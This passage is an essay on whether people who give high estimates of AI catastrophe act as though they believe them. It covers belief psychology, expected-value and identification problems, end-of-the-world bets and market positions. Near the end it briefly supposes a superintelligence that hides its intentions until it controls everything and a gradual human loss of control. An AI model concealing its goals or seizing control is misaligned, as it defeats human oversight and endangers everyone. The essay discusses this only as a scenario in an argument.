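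Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, illustrates the difference between intuitive and reflective beliefs with Pizzagate, a false rumour from the 2016 American election that a Washington pizzeria had a child sex-trafficking ring in its basement. *Conspiracy theories are dangerous even if they don't affect behavior* (Millman, 2022) retells his example. Edgar Maddison Welch drove to the pizzeria with assault weapons and demanded that the staff release the victims. Another believer left a bad online review that complained about the pizza, endorsed the rumour and mentioned bringing the children along. Welch's belief was intuitive and the reviewer's was reflective. Supposedly millions endorsed the rumour, but only Welch stormed the restaurant.

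Little would follow from comparing people who warn about AI to the reviewer, because a belief can be true, well founded and firmly held while having almost no effect on conduct. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Mercier says that people can hold reflective beliefs just as strongly as intuitive ones. He strongly believes that the Earth is spinning, for example, but doesn't feel carsick. People can learn about a catastrophe that has never happened only from argument and testimony, so most beliefs about it probably start out as reflective.

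The reviewer looks so bad because a parent who believed the rumour had the obvious and easy alternative of eating somewhere else. For the comparison to hold, a critic has to find something equally easy that a person with a high p(doom) would clearly do if she believed her own estimate, but doesn't.

The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen gives a different account of religious belief in *Religion as Make-Believe* (2023). He distinguishes factual belief from what he calls religious credence, a term unrelated to credence as a degree of confidence. Factual belief guides inference and action whenever it is relevant, and it changes with the evidence. Religious credence signals loyalty to a group and supplies an outlook on how to live. It resists evidence, is kept separate from factual beliefs, and stops guiding behaviour when it is important to be right.

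If p(doom) worked like this, the people who profess it would speak fervently among fellow believers but handle their money like anyone else, and they would hardly change their estimates in response to events. Some may fit that description, but Hinton shortened his timelines as the technology improved, as people do with factual beliefs. A group may also revise its estimates together to stay in agreement, so a better sign of factual belief is that someone sometimes changes her estimate in a direction her friends dislike.

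### Failing to act and declining to act

People also fail to act even when they are certain of what will happen. A smoker may be sure that cigarettes will shorten his life, think that he ought to stop, and light another. Philosophers call this weakness of will. Donald Davidson, in *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970), described it as intentionally doing one thing while judging that another available action would be better, all things considered. The smoker doesn't need more evidence about cancer, but he might stop if cigarettes were harder to get or if he had promised his daughter he would.

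Weakness of will explains fewer cases than it seems to. Someone who keeps saving for retirement is weak-willed only if she has concluded that she should stop. A better example is someone who thinks she ought to quit her job at an AI lab but puts it off every month. Schwitzgebel suspects that some cases people describe as weakness of will are really cases of in-between belief, particularly when the person both reasons and acts as if something she outwardly denies were true.

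A person can also refuse, on principle, to act on an argument that she can't fault. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and rationalist writer, defends this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic disasters, and being convinced first by him, then by the rebuttals, then by the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that he could be talked into almost anything about ancient history, so finding an argument convincing was little evidence that it was true. He decided to ignore such arguments and keep his earlier beliefs, which were roughly what the experts thought.

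In terms of probability, an argument should move someone only if she was more likely to meet such a convincing one if its conclusion is true than if it is false:

odds after = odds before × P(an argument this convincing, if true) / P(an argument this convincing, if false)

If clever people can argue as well for false conclusions as for true ones, hearing a good argument shouldn't change the odds that its conclusion is true. If a listener starts at 1% and thinks the argument is twice as likely to turn up when its conclusion is true as when it is false, she should move to about 2%, even if she can't find anything wrong with it.

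Alexander notes with approval that even very clever people who can't refute Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation don't arrange their lives around it. Similarly, someone can see no flaw in the case for AI doom and still not expect doom. If asked for her p(doom), she may give the number the argument supports or the lower number she believes after discounting it. Only the lower number should guide what she does, and critics who have heard the higher number will think her a hypocrite.

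This defence has limits. If her 40% already includes the discount, she can't apply it again when she makes a decision. Distrusting arguments doesn't bring her estimate back to zero either, because Alexander falls back on expert opinion, and the median AI researcher in AI Impacts' survey gave 10%.

### Numbers that were never firm

In the cases so far, the person has some view of her own, even if it doesn't guide her actions. Survey research suggests that people may answer to support their side, or because someone asked.

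Democrats and Republicans give different answers to factual questions, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president, and their answers tend to favor their own party. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock and colleagues tested whether rewarding correct answers would reduce this difference. In the first experiment, part of a national survey in 2008, they told a randomly chosen group that correct answers would improve their chances of winning a gift certificate. The difference between the parties was about 55% smaller in this group than among people who were offered nothing. In the second experiment, with online workers, small payments for correct answers reduced the difference by about 60%. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for "don't know", the reduction was about 80%.

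Much of the disagreement seems to have been cheering for a party. The extra effect of paying for "don't know" suggests that many people had no real opinion on the facts and had been giving their party's answer. Payment may also have encouraged some people to guess what the researchers thought was correct, so the experiment doesn't show that everyone privately agreed.

Nobody can collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction, but researchers could pay people for accurate predictions about what AI systems will do in the next year. If people with a high p(doom) made alarming predictions when unpaid but ordinary ones when paid for accuracy, that would be much better evidence of cheering than the fact that they save for a pension.

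P(doom) figures can also depend on the answer format. In work published with its 2023 report *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the public's estimates of extinction risk differed by orders of magnitude between two formats. The median for extinction caused by AI was a few per cent when people gave a percentage, but well below one in a million when they filled in a "1 in X" figure and were shown the odds of some rare events for comparison.

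It would be silly to accuse someone of failing to act on her 3% estimate if she would have said one in ten million on a different form. She probably had a vague sense that extinction was possible but unlikely, and chose a number to express it. On a percentage scale, 1% looks very small. The respondents were members of the public, and someone who has worked on the question for years may have a steadier estimate. But anyone who judges a person's conduct by her p(doom) should first check that she gives about the same figure when asked in another way.

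The number someone gives may also reflect their mood. In *Against a General Factor of Doom*, Heninger (2022) was puzzled that, in a survey of climate experts, those who expected severe damage and had little faith in current efforts were more opposed to geoengineering than their colleagues, though one might expect them to be more open to it. He guessed that they were answering every question from a general feeling of doom. Alignment researchers might be doing the same when they estimate how soon human-level AI will arrive, how hard it is to teach a machine values, and how hard it would be to enforce rules on AI companies. The answers need not go together, so if they nearly always did, a general feeling might be producing them.

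Heninger says he has no good evidence that this happens. He checked a few pairs of questions in an AI Impacts survey and the answers didn't look correlated, but the respondents were machine learning researchers in general, not people who work on AI safety. If he is right about some people, their p(doom) will predict how gloomy they are better than it predicts what they do.

### People who say less than they fear

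People can also say less than they believe, as when someone expects a disaster and plays it down. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran describes a related habit he calls preference falsification, which is misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. He extends the idea to what people know and believe. Each person who keeps quiet makes the others think fewer people agree with them, so the silence can last a long time and then end suddenly once a few people speak.

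Coxon has claimed that executives at AI companies are privately more afraid than they admit. If so, their public statements are a poor guide to what they expect, and their unannounced precautions might be a better one. Less senior people have similar reasons to be careful. To avoid sounding like a crank or losing her job, an engineer who thinks the risk is 10% may say she doesn't like to put a number on it.

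Mercier's interview supports the idea that real fear can make people quieter. He contrasts conspiracy theorists, who loudly accuse a CIA they consider all-powerful of murder without worrying that it will kill them, with an employee who has seen her boss shredding documents. The employee fears for her job, so she says nothing or contacts a journalist anonymously. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the employee fears the people she would be accusing, whereas nobody who warns about superintelligence expects it to punish them tomorrow, though their employer might.

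More than one of these explanations can be true of the same person. An observer can roughly tell them apart by what that person anticipates and what would change how she lives.

| Explanation | What the person anticipates | What would change their conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in belief | No catastrophe | A real change in what they expect |
| In-between belief | Catastrophe in some respects, a normal future in others | Slow, deliberate work on habits |
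| Alief | Catastrophe on reflection, though the gut expects normal life | Seeing the danger at first hand |
| Reflective belief | Little that bears on their plans | First-hand evidence, or an obvious thing to do |
| Religious credence | A normal future when mistakes are costly | Being among fellow believers |
| Weakness of will | Catastrophe | An easier way to act, or a binding promise |
| Epistemic learned helplessness | Less than the argument implies | Evidence they trust more than clever arguments |
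| Cheering | What they would say if paid to be right | New facts, but not more cheering |
| No settled estimate | Nothing definite | Working out a view of their own |
| Saying less than they fear | More than they admit | Less to lose by acting openly |

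## Inferring belief from behaviour: the argument and its premises

Nobody can directly observe what another person anticipates, so critics try to infer it from what she does. Their charge against someone with a high p(doom) can be written as the following numbered argument.

1. She says that AI has a high chance of killing everyone, perhaps within ten years.
2. Anyone who believed that would do X, for example stop saving for retirement.
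3. She does not do X.
4. Therefore she does not believe it.

If the three premises are true, the conclusion follows. The psychologist Paul Bloom came close to making this argument after he heard a computer science professor tell a festival audience that there was a 99% chance of AI making humanity extinct in about ten years. According to the LessWrong post *You can't really bet on doom*, Bloom asked the professor whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education. The professor avoided the questions, and Bloom guessed that the professor's views had no effect on how he lived. The economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have often challenged people with a high p(doom) in much the same way.

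Bloom may well have been right, but he never learnt whether the professor was saving, so he was guessing at the third premise as well as the conclusion. Critics often have to guess, because few people make their finances public, and some things a worried person might do, such as visiting her parents more often, don't look like signs of worry to outsiders.

Some critics go further and conclude that if the speaker doesn't believe the warning, nobody else needs to worry about it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, discusses a version of this inference in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (Mowshowitz 2023). He says that a possibility still has to be taken into account even if no one will stake their life on it, though he thinks it is natural to assume otherwise. A speaker's disbelief is poor evidence that the danger isn't real, just as a doctor's smoking is poor evidence that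 smoking is safe.

### What would a believer do?

Most of the argument's problems lie in the claim that a believer would do X. That claim holds only if X would be better for her when doom is likely, she can do it, her morals permit it, and she usually acts on her beliefs. Any of these conditions can fail while she still expects the catastrophe.

X may not be better for her. Jeff Kaufman works on detecting dangerous pathogens, and in *Personal AI Planning* (jefftk, 2024) he wrote that AI could bring serious changes within two to five years. He takes this into account at work, because AI makes it easier to design a pathogen. At home he saves for retirement, books dance gigs a year or more ahead, and raises his children for what he calls "the world of the recent past". He reasons that if AI becomes extremely capable, people will probably all be rich or all be dead, so his savings will hardly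 matter. His private choices matter most if AI turns out to be no bigger a change than the internet was, so he plans for that. *You can't really bet on doom* makes the same argument with a more extreme example. Someone who thinks there is a 95% chance that the universe will vanish overnight should plan for the other 5%, in which she will want her retirement savings.

X may also be unavailable. Critics sometimes ask why people who expect doom don't borrow all they can and spend it. Mowshowitz replies that most people have few good ways to borrow apart from a mortgage, and that anyone who takes out a loan due in 2033 has to be ready to repay it if the world still exists then. It can also be hard to know what X would be. *You can't really bet on doom* points out that society supplies a ready-made plan for a normal future, with a degree, a house and a pension, but none for a world that may end.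 Different catastrophes also call for different preparations. A bunker might be useful after a nuclear war, but it is hard to see how it would help against a superintelligence that wanted everyone dead.

Her morals may rule X out. Someone who expects AI to advance very fast might expect shares in AI companies to do well, but Mowshowitz advises against buying them where the company could be short of funds, because the money would speed up the thing she fears. Violence is the extreme case. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, describes people who reacted to Coxon's resignation from Anthropic by saying that anyone who really believed his warning would be bombing data centres. But a person who thinks it wrong to kill some people to save others won't do that however high her p(doom), just as a pacifist may refuse to enlist even when she is certain that the enemy is about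 to invade. Goedecke adds the practical reasons that nobody can bomb every data centre and that many researchers think humanity's best hope is for someone careful to build superintelligence first.

Finally, she may be someone who often fails to act on what she believes. Plenty of people have never made a will, even though they know they will die. Mowshowitz believes that many people who worry about AI keep the worry separate from the rest of their thinking and live as though there were no risk.

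This last condition gives the believer a weaker defence than the others. If X would do her no good, or she can't do it, or she thinks it wrong, then a completely convinced person would behave the same way. But if she simply doesn't act on the belief, a critic can say that this was his complaint. It helps to look at how she treats her other beliefs. A woman who puts off the dentist and has never compared insurance policies is probably doing the same with AI. It would be more suspicious if she planned in detail for every risk except AI.

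The charge is also fairer against some claims than others. When people say that the world is definitely ending soon, Mowshowitz thinks it reasonable to check whether they act on it, since it is easy to say. When they say that it might end and that nobody knows when, he thinks the same question easily turns into a "gotcha", because much of normal life still makes sense. By that standard, Bloom's question was fair, because the man he asked had just said 99%.

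### One choice and two unknowns

The expected-value calculation makes this more exact. Suppose that X would leave a person better off by G if the catastrophe comes and worse off by L if it doesn't, and that p is her probability of catastrophe. Then X has the higher expected value when

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > L / (G + L).

Axios compared AI risk to a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, and the formula shows why that comparison is persuasive. Say the passenger values her life 10,000 times as much as the trip. Staying off the plane saves her life if it would have crashed and loses her the trip if it wouldn't have, so she should refuse to board at any risk above about 0.01%. If she boards, either she doesn't believe the 10% figure or she has very unusual values.

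Now suppose X is spending her retirement savings on a year of travel. This might leave her better off by 1 if the world is about to end and worse off by 3 if she has to live through a poor old age. She should do it only if p is above 75%, so a woman who says 40% and keeps saving is acting consistently with her estimate. If X would not benefit her in a catastrophe, G is zero and no p below 100% would justify it.

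An observer who sees her decline X therefore learns only that her p is below L / (G + L), and he usually doesn't know G or L. A woman at 10% for whom G is nine times L will be indifferent between doing X and declining it, and so will a woman at 90% for whom L is nine times G. Judging how strongly people believe in the danger by how little they save can even rank them in the wrong order. The Point's *Dispatches from the present* describes a friend who put the danger at about 10% and was considering not saving for retirement. Mowshowitz, who thought it very likely that AI would wipe out everything of value if people built it reasonably soon, told his readers to keep saving.

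### When money is worth more in some futures than in others

An observer can't always solve this by watching more choices. Economists do estimate probabilities from behaviour. If a man will pay up to £30 for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains tomorrow, the obvious estimate is that he thinks rain is 30% likely. But this assumes that £100 is worth the same to him whether or not it rains. If it is worth more to him in one case than in the other, he has what economists call state-dependent utility, and even a complete record of his choices can't reveal his probabilities.

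In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2023) illustrates the problem with a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover within a year. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. With the policy, she is $90,000 better off if he stays paralysed and $10,000 worse off if he recovers. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 10% chance of staying paralysed. But she loves him, and she would enjoy the money more if he were well enough to share it. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her when he recovers, she must put the chance of continued paralysis at 25%. If it is worth nine times as much, she must put it at 50%.

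This is called the identification problem. Expected utility multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value, so an observer can change the probabilities, adjust the values to compensate, and still predict the same choices. For example, someone might choose as if catastrophe had a probability of 40%. An observer could suppose that she puts it at 20%, but that everything she cares about counts twice as much if the catastrophe comes and three-quarters as much if it doesn't. The products are the same (0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6), so both descriptions fit every choice she could make.

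Leonard Savage's 1954 theory is the standard account of how to derive probabilities from choices. In a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, Savage admitted that this problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Since then, researchers have usually assumed that money is worth the same in every outcome. Tsakas calls that assumption arbitrary, because infinitely many other assumptions fit the same choices.

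A similar problem affects attempts to use money to measure how likely someone thinks an event is. Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler studied three methods in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999): lotteries, rules that score a forecast for accuracy, and promissory notes that pay out if the event happens. All three work if each extra pound is worth as much to the person as the last. Otherwise, they can fail when she has something else at stake in the event. A farmer who thinks hail only 10% likely might pay £20 for a note that pays £100 after a hailstorm, because hail would ruin him and he would badly need the money. Kadane and Winkler call the requirement that she have no other stake the no-stakes condition, which nobody meets when the event is human extinction.

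Extinction is also the most extreme case of state-dependent utility, since money is worth nothing to anyone afterwards. If a person chooses between two things she would receive only after the date of the catastrophe, her p(doom) doesn't affect her choice. This is one reason bets on doom are so hard to design. The possibility that AI goes well can distort her choices too. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI*, another LessWrong post, suggests that $1,000 saved today might become $1,000,000 by 2040, when there could be far better things to buy, though it says it is very unclear whether money will still be worth anything. Someone who takes the possibility of such returns seriously could expect a high chance of doom soon and still save more than her neighbours.

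Economists have proposed ways around the problem, most of which require information beyond a person's ordinary choices. Wakker (1987) explains in *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility* that Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind showed in 1983 how to recover a person's probabilities if one also knows what she would prefer under some hypothetical set of probabilities. Her hypothetical preferences show how much each outcome matters to her, and her actual choices then show how likely she thinks each one is.

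A critic could use the same idea informally. If a woman puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 40% and keeps paying into her pension, he could ask her at what probability she would stop. If she says 80% and can explain why, the pension is no reason to doubt her 40%. If she says 20%, one of her two answers must be wrong, or she isn't doing what she thinks she should. The critic has to take her word for what she would do, and he may not want to if he suspects her of belief in belief, so it is best to ask before she knows the purpose of the question.

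Tsakas's own solution is to ask about something related that the person has no stake in. Suppose the paralysed husband has a 50% chance of getting an experimental drug in a trial, and nobody tells his wife whether he got it. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he had, so a researcher can use ordinary bets to measure how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug. Say her answer is 70% if he has recovered and 40% if he hasn't. These average out to 50% only if she puts his overall chance of recovery at one in three, which implies that she gives him a 20% chance without the drug. The method could work for an AI catastrophe that she expected to survive, but not for extinction, because she couldn't be paid for a bet settled after her death.

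### Conduct as evidence by degrees

Conduct can still be evidence of what a person believes. The numbered argument is meant to prove that she doesn't believe what she says, but a critic could claim only that her conduct makes disbelief more likely. As with Dennett's example of prayer, this weaker claim depends on whether people who expect catastrophe save for retirement less often than people who only say they expect it.

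Nobody has measured these frequencies, so the figures here are only an illustration. Suppose an observer is initially 70% sure that a woman really expects the catastrophe she describes. He thinks 70% of people who really expect it save for retirement anyway, for the sorts of reasons Kaufman gives, and that the figure is 90% for people who only say they expect it.

| What he finds | Probability if she expects it | Probability if she only professes it | His new confidence that she expects it |
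|---|---|---|---|
| She saves | 0.7 | 0.9 | about 65% |
| She does not save | 0.3 | 0.1 | about 88% |

If she saves, the observer's new confidence is (0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.49 / 0.76, or about 65%. If she doesn't, it is (0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.21 / 0.24, or about 88%. On these figures the sceptic is right that her pension counts against her, but it lowers the observer's confidence by only about 5 points. The missing sacrifice is much weaker evidence than an actual one, which would have raised his confidence by about 18 points.

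This happens because the observer already thought there was a 76% chance that he would find her saving. The averaging rule that Carlsmith applied to changing one's mind about AI holds here too, so finding that she saves can change the observer's belief only a little, while finding that she doesn't can change it a lot.

In a group where hardly anyone saves, the result is reversed. Among students, perhaps 20% of those who expect catastrophe save and 30% of the others do. Learning that a student doesn't save would raise the observer's confidence that she expects catastrophe only from 70% to about 73%, while learning that she does save would lower it to about 61%. *You can't really bet on doom* makes the related point that spending freely is a poor signal of belief because some people would do it anyway.

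A determined critic will say that the table overstates how many people who really expected catastrophe would go on saving. If only 10% of them would, finding that she saves should cut the observer's confidence that she believes it from 70% to about 21%. The real disagreement is over that percentage, and the four conditions on X matter because each is a reason to think it is higher. The critic could also point to several ordinary choices at once. Three independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the pension in the table, would bring 70% down to about 52%. But a pension, a mortgage and a school savings plan are not independent. Someone who plans for the future in which everybody survives will have all three for the same reason, so the second and third add little.

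The starting figure of 70% also matters, and it has to come from other evidence. Goedecke argues that people who warn about AI deserve to be treated as sincere, because they have explained their view at length for two decades, and Yudkowsky was publishing papers on it by 2008, when it sounded like science fiction. That history is good evidence that he didn't invent the fear to sell today's AI products, but weaker evidence that someone who took up the view last year, after all her colleagues had, is sincere.

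### What the critic would accept

In Yudkowsky's example, the man who claims to own a dragon knows in advance that every test will fail to find it, and he has an excuse ready for each one. One can check whether critics are doing something similar by asking what a person with a high p(doom) could do to convince them that the belief is sincere.

*You can't really bet on doom* includes an imaginary conversation in which a sceptic asks why he should take a believer seriously if the believer saves for retirement. The believer replies that he has spent all his savings on a debauched farewell tour, a factory for turning petroleum into glucose, and a bunker full of weapons and tinned food. The sceptic apologises, agrees that the believer is clearly a very serious person, and walks slowly away without making eye contact.

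Real cases are similar. When Soares said he had stopped saving because he didn't expect the world to be around, Tangermann, in *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, reported it under the label "AI Death Cult". Coxon gave up his job, and Goedecke notes that some people explained his announcement as self-promotion or a way to raise share prices. The writer Cory Doctorow, in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), calls worrying about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy", though he also says he sees kindred spirits among the worriers.

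Yudkowsky gives a much grimmer example in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, wrote in 1631 that accusers took everything an accused woman did as proof of her guilt. If she had led a bad life, she was guilty, and if she had led a good one, she was also guilty, because witches try to appear virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof. Someone who saw a single case would hear only half of this reasoning, but Spee had heard enough confessions to see that opposite behaviour led to the same verdict.

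The comparison is a little unfair to the critics of AI warnings, since the accusations usually come from different people. Bloom asked about the professor's savings, but someone else called Soares part of a death cult. Anyone who calls a person a cultist is also accusing her of believing too much, and so accepts that she is sincere. But a critic is inconsistent if he says both that keeping a pension shows she is pretending and that giving it up would be a publicity stunt. If he thinks 30% of pretenders would give up their pensions for show, the same proportion as in the table for people who really expect catastrophe, then giving one up is no evidence of belief. But keeping one is then no evidence of pretence either, because 70% of each group would do so.

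So a critic ought to say what X is, and how many believers he would expect to do it, before he finds out whether a particular person does. He should choose something that would be worth doing if doom were likely, that she can easily do and thinks permissible, and that would leave her little worse off if she turned out to be wrong. Small adjustments meet these conditions better than drastic ones. Mowshowitz, who mostly recommends living normally, thinks it sensible to do the most important things on one's list early. Kaufman would now be wary of tying up money for years, and thinks buying solar panels may have been a mistake for that reason. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thread *How much money should we be saving for retirement* proposes multiplying one's normal retirement saving by the chance that transformative AI won't arrive first. Under that rule, someone who saw a 40%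 chance of it arriving first would still save 60% of the normal amount, and an observer who asked only whether she had a pension would miss the difference.

The critic has a good reply, close to Schwitzgebel's warning about excuses. Each of the believer's explanations may be reasonable, but if her belief is compatible with anything she might do, it isn't guiding what she does. Because of the identification problem, an observer can't work out her probability from her choices, but that probability could still affect them. If her values stay the same and her p(doom) rises from 1% to 40%, one would expect something in her life to change.

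Someone who says AI may kill everyone is the person best placed to say how that belief affects her behaviour, so a critic can ask what she would do differently if she became convinced tomorrow that the risk was only 1%. Kaufman has at least a partial answer, because his view of AI affects how urgently he works on detecting pathogens. Someone who campaigns to stop AI could say that she would return to her old career. A retired woman with no influence over AI and no wish to travel might honestly answer that she would change nothing, and one could still believe her. A researcher in her thirties who gave the same answer would have more to explain.

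## Bets and market positions on the end of the world

A critic who doubts that someone believes her stated p(doom) can offer her a bet. Rationalists have long treated willingness to bet as a test of real belief, because someone who will lose money if she is wrong has a reason to say only what she expects. But she could never collect on an ordinary bet that everyone will die, so she should refuse one even if she is certain they will.

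### Paying the pessimist first

Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect after it does, so when Caplan and Yudkowsky made such a bet in January 2017, Caplan, the optimist, paid in advance. He sent Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to send back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. If Yudkowsky is right, he can spend the $100 in the meantime and never has to repay it.

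Caplan gives the full terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". If Yudkowsky dies first, his heir owes the money, provided the heir has inherited more than $200. Caplan would also formally win if somebody deliberately used an AI under their control to end the world.

Caplan sees his bet with Yudkowsky mainly as a bet that real interest rates (rates after inflation) stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could have doubled his $100 in 13 years anyway (1.055 to the power of 13 is about 2). At a real interest rate of 2%, $200 in 13 years is worth about $155 today, so Yudkowsky gets $100 now in exchange for a debt worth $155 that he pays only if the world survives. He breaks even if the chance of survival is 100/155, or about 65%, so he expects to gain if he puts the chance of doom above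 about 35%.

A pessimist might also fail to pay for some other reason, such as bankruptcy. Suppose she has to repay k times the advance after T years, the real interest rate is r, and d is the chance that she defaults even though the world survives. She breaks even when her probability of doom is

p = 1 − (1 + r)^T / (k × (1 − d))

A 10% chance that the pessimist defaults lowers the break-even p(doom) in the 2017 bet from 35% to 28%. If the optimist agrees with her about the discount rate (r) and the chance of default (d), he breaks even at the same p(doom), so both expect to profit when her estimate is above it and his is below it.

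Betting that the world will end is some evidence of a high p(doom), but Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan was for a tiny sum, and he had another motive. He had Caplan announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to stop the world from being destroyed.

Declining the bet is even weaker evidence. Nobody repays a bank loan after extinction either, so anyone who can borrow at a real rate below 5.5% should prefer the bank, whatever her p(doom). If she sets aside $155 now to be sure of repaying the bet, she also has $55 less to spend until 2030, even if she is right about doom. She benefits only if she spends the $100 and relies on future income to cover the debt, which a careful lender wouldn't want.

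### Colbourn's two bets

Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, made a much larger bet in 2024. He thought human-level AI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to end in doom if it came. Vasco Grilo, who put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year, gave €10,000 to PauseAI. In return, if Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. Grilo calculated that the bet would beat investing in shares if he expected to receive at least 60% of the repayment, and he expected about 90%.

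Doubling the money in under four years amounts to a real interest rate of about 21% a year, and several people told Colbourn to borrow instead. He replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, and that a loan secured on his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year. At that rate he would have owed about €14,000, although he could have lost the collateral if his cryptocurrency had fallen sharply in value. He bet mainly to show publicly that he was serious, and because he thought €10,000 would do far more good at PauseAI in 2024 than twice as much at the end of 2027.

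The poor terms make the bet better evidence of Colbourn's sincerity, because someone who only professed to expect doom would be agreeing to lose a lot of money. The bet is less useful for estimating his p(doom), since a campaigner who thought doom fairly unlikely might accept the same terms to fund the campaign. Colbourn said he would bet up to $250,000, but he struggled to find a way to guarantee repayment. He had heard that a contract secured on his house might not be enforceable, and an escrow account would have tied up the money he wanted to use.

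In 2026 he also accepted Caplan's original terms. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports paying him $250 in exchange for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan points out that this bet doubles his money in less than four years instead of about 13. The break-even figures, which assume a real interest rate of 2%, show that the shorter period also makes accepting the bet stronger evidence of belief.

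| Bet | Advance | Repayment before inflation | Due | Break-even chance of doom | Break-even with a 10% chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 1 January 2030 | 35% | 28% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | End of 2027 | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 1 January 2030 | 46% | 40% |

None of the three has come due. When Colbourn made the bet with Grilo, he thought there was an even chance of extinction by a little after January 2028, so by his own odds the bet was close to breaking even on the money alone.

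People can avoid most of these difficulties by betting on something that leaves everyone alive to collect. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others stake $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. They break even if the probability of such growth is 20%, or somewhat higher if they think money will matter less to them in such a rich economy. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a similar bet with Karnofsky, who suspects that AI will transform the world economy but is undecided whether the change will be good or bad. Bets like these can show whether people mean their timelines, but they are much weaker evidence of whether people expect to die.

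### Cowen's challenge

Cowen thinks believers can use the financial markets, so they don't need to find someone to bet with. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he suggested that they short some markets or "go long volatility". Shorting a share means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later, which makes money if the price falls. Going long volatility means buying contracts that gain value when prices swing sharply.

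He made the advice more specific in August 2026, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*. He said believers should keep most of their money invested as usual and spend 5,000 or 10,000 a year on put options far "out of the money". A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price. For example, the right to sell a share index at half its present level is cheap, and it pays nothing unless the market more than halves.

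Cowen was replying to the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a real risk that it kills everyone. Chivers said shorting would lose money if the economy boomed and be pointless if everyone died. Cowen answered that most bad scenarios pass through a period of great alarm in which people could sell their puts at a profit. He suspects the worriers don't buy puts because, deep down, they think things won't be that bad.

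Whether the puts are any use depends on how the disaster happens.

| What happens | Put options | Shares in AI companies | Advance from an optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction without warning | Useless | May rise first, then useless | She keeps it |
| Visible disasters, then extinction | Pay while money still buys things | Probably fall | She keeps it |
| AI companies prosper while people slowly lose control | Expire worthless | Rise | She repays double if people are still alive |
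| AI goes well | Expire worthless | Rise | She repays double |

Suppose a put returns 50 times its price in a crash, so it is worth buying if the chance of a crash is above 2% a year. If a buyer puts the chance of an ordinary crash that large at 1% a year, AI has to add at least another 1%. A p(doom) of 20% over ten years is about 2.2% a year, so buying makes sense if she thinks nearly half of that risk would cause a market crash first, with enough time left to use the money. At a p(doom) of 50% over ten years, about 15% of the risk would be enough. The put would also pay out in AI disasters that stop short of extinction, which helps Cowen's case.

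Some believers say there would be no warning, because a superintelligence would hide its intentions until it controlled everything. Cowen finds this absurd, though not strictly self-contradictory. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), he points out that anyone making this argument is already worried, and asks why the evidence that persuaded them would never persuade investors. He adds that someone who buys puts with her savings and then dies suddenly won't have lived any worse in the meantime.

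This is a good reply to anyone who expects years of obvious trouble and still says that no position could pay. It is weaker against someone persuaded by an argument about what a capable AI would conceal, since she may expect the years before a takeover to look profitable. Investors could also come to fear the same thing and still keep their shares because the companies are making so much money.

*You can't really bet on doom* raises the problem of timing. Someone who buys put options to bet on a collapse between 2028 and 2030 might see record growth in those years, lose her money, and then die in a collapse in 2032. Waiting is expensive because the options expire and she has to keep buying new ones. The post recommends betting on intermediate events instead, which would also show whether a person's picture of AI is any good.

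The newsletter Strange Loop Canon reports two common answers to Cowen. Some worriers say that nobody can trade on something so unforeseeable. Others say they did act on their beliefs, by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and got rich. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, explains why the second group bought instead of selling. People who worry about AI think that it will become enormously powerful and that it might therefore kill everyone. The belief in AI's power matters more to an investor, and its opposite is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias admits it is a little embarrassing for the worriers that their view is so hard to distinguish from optimism.

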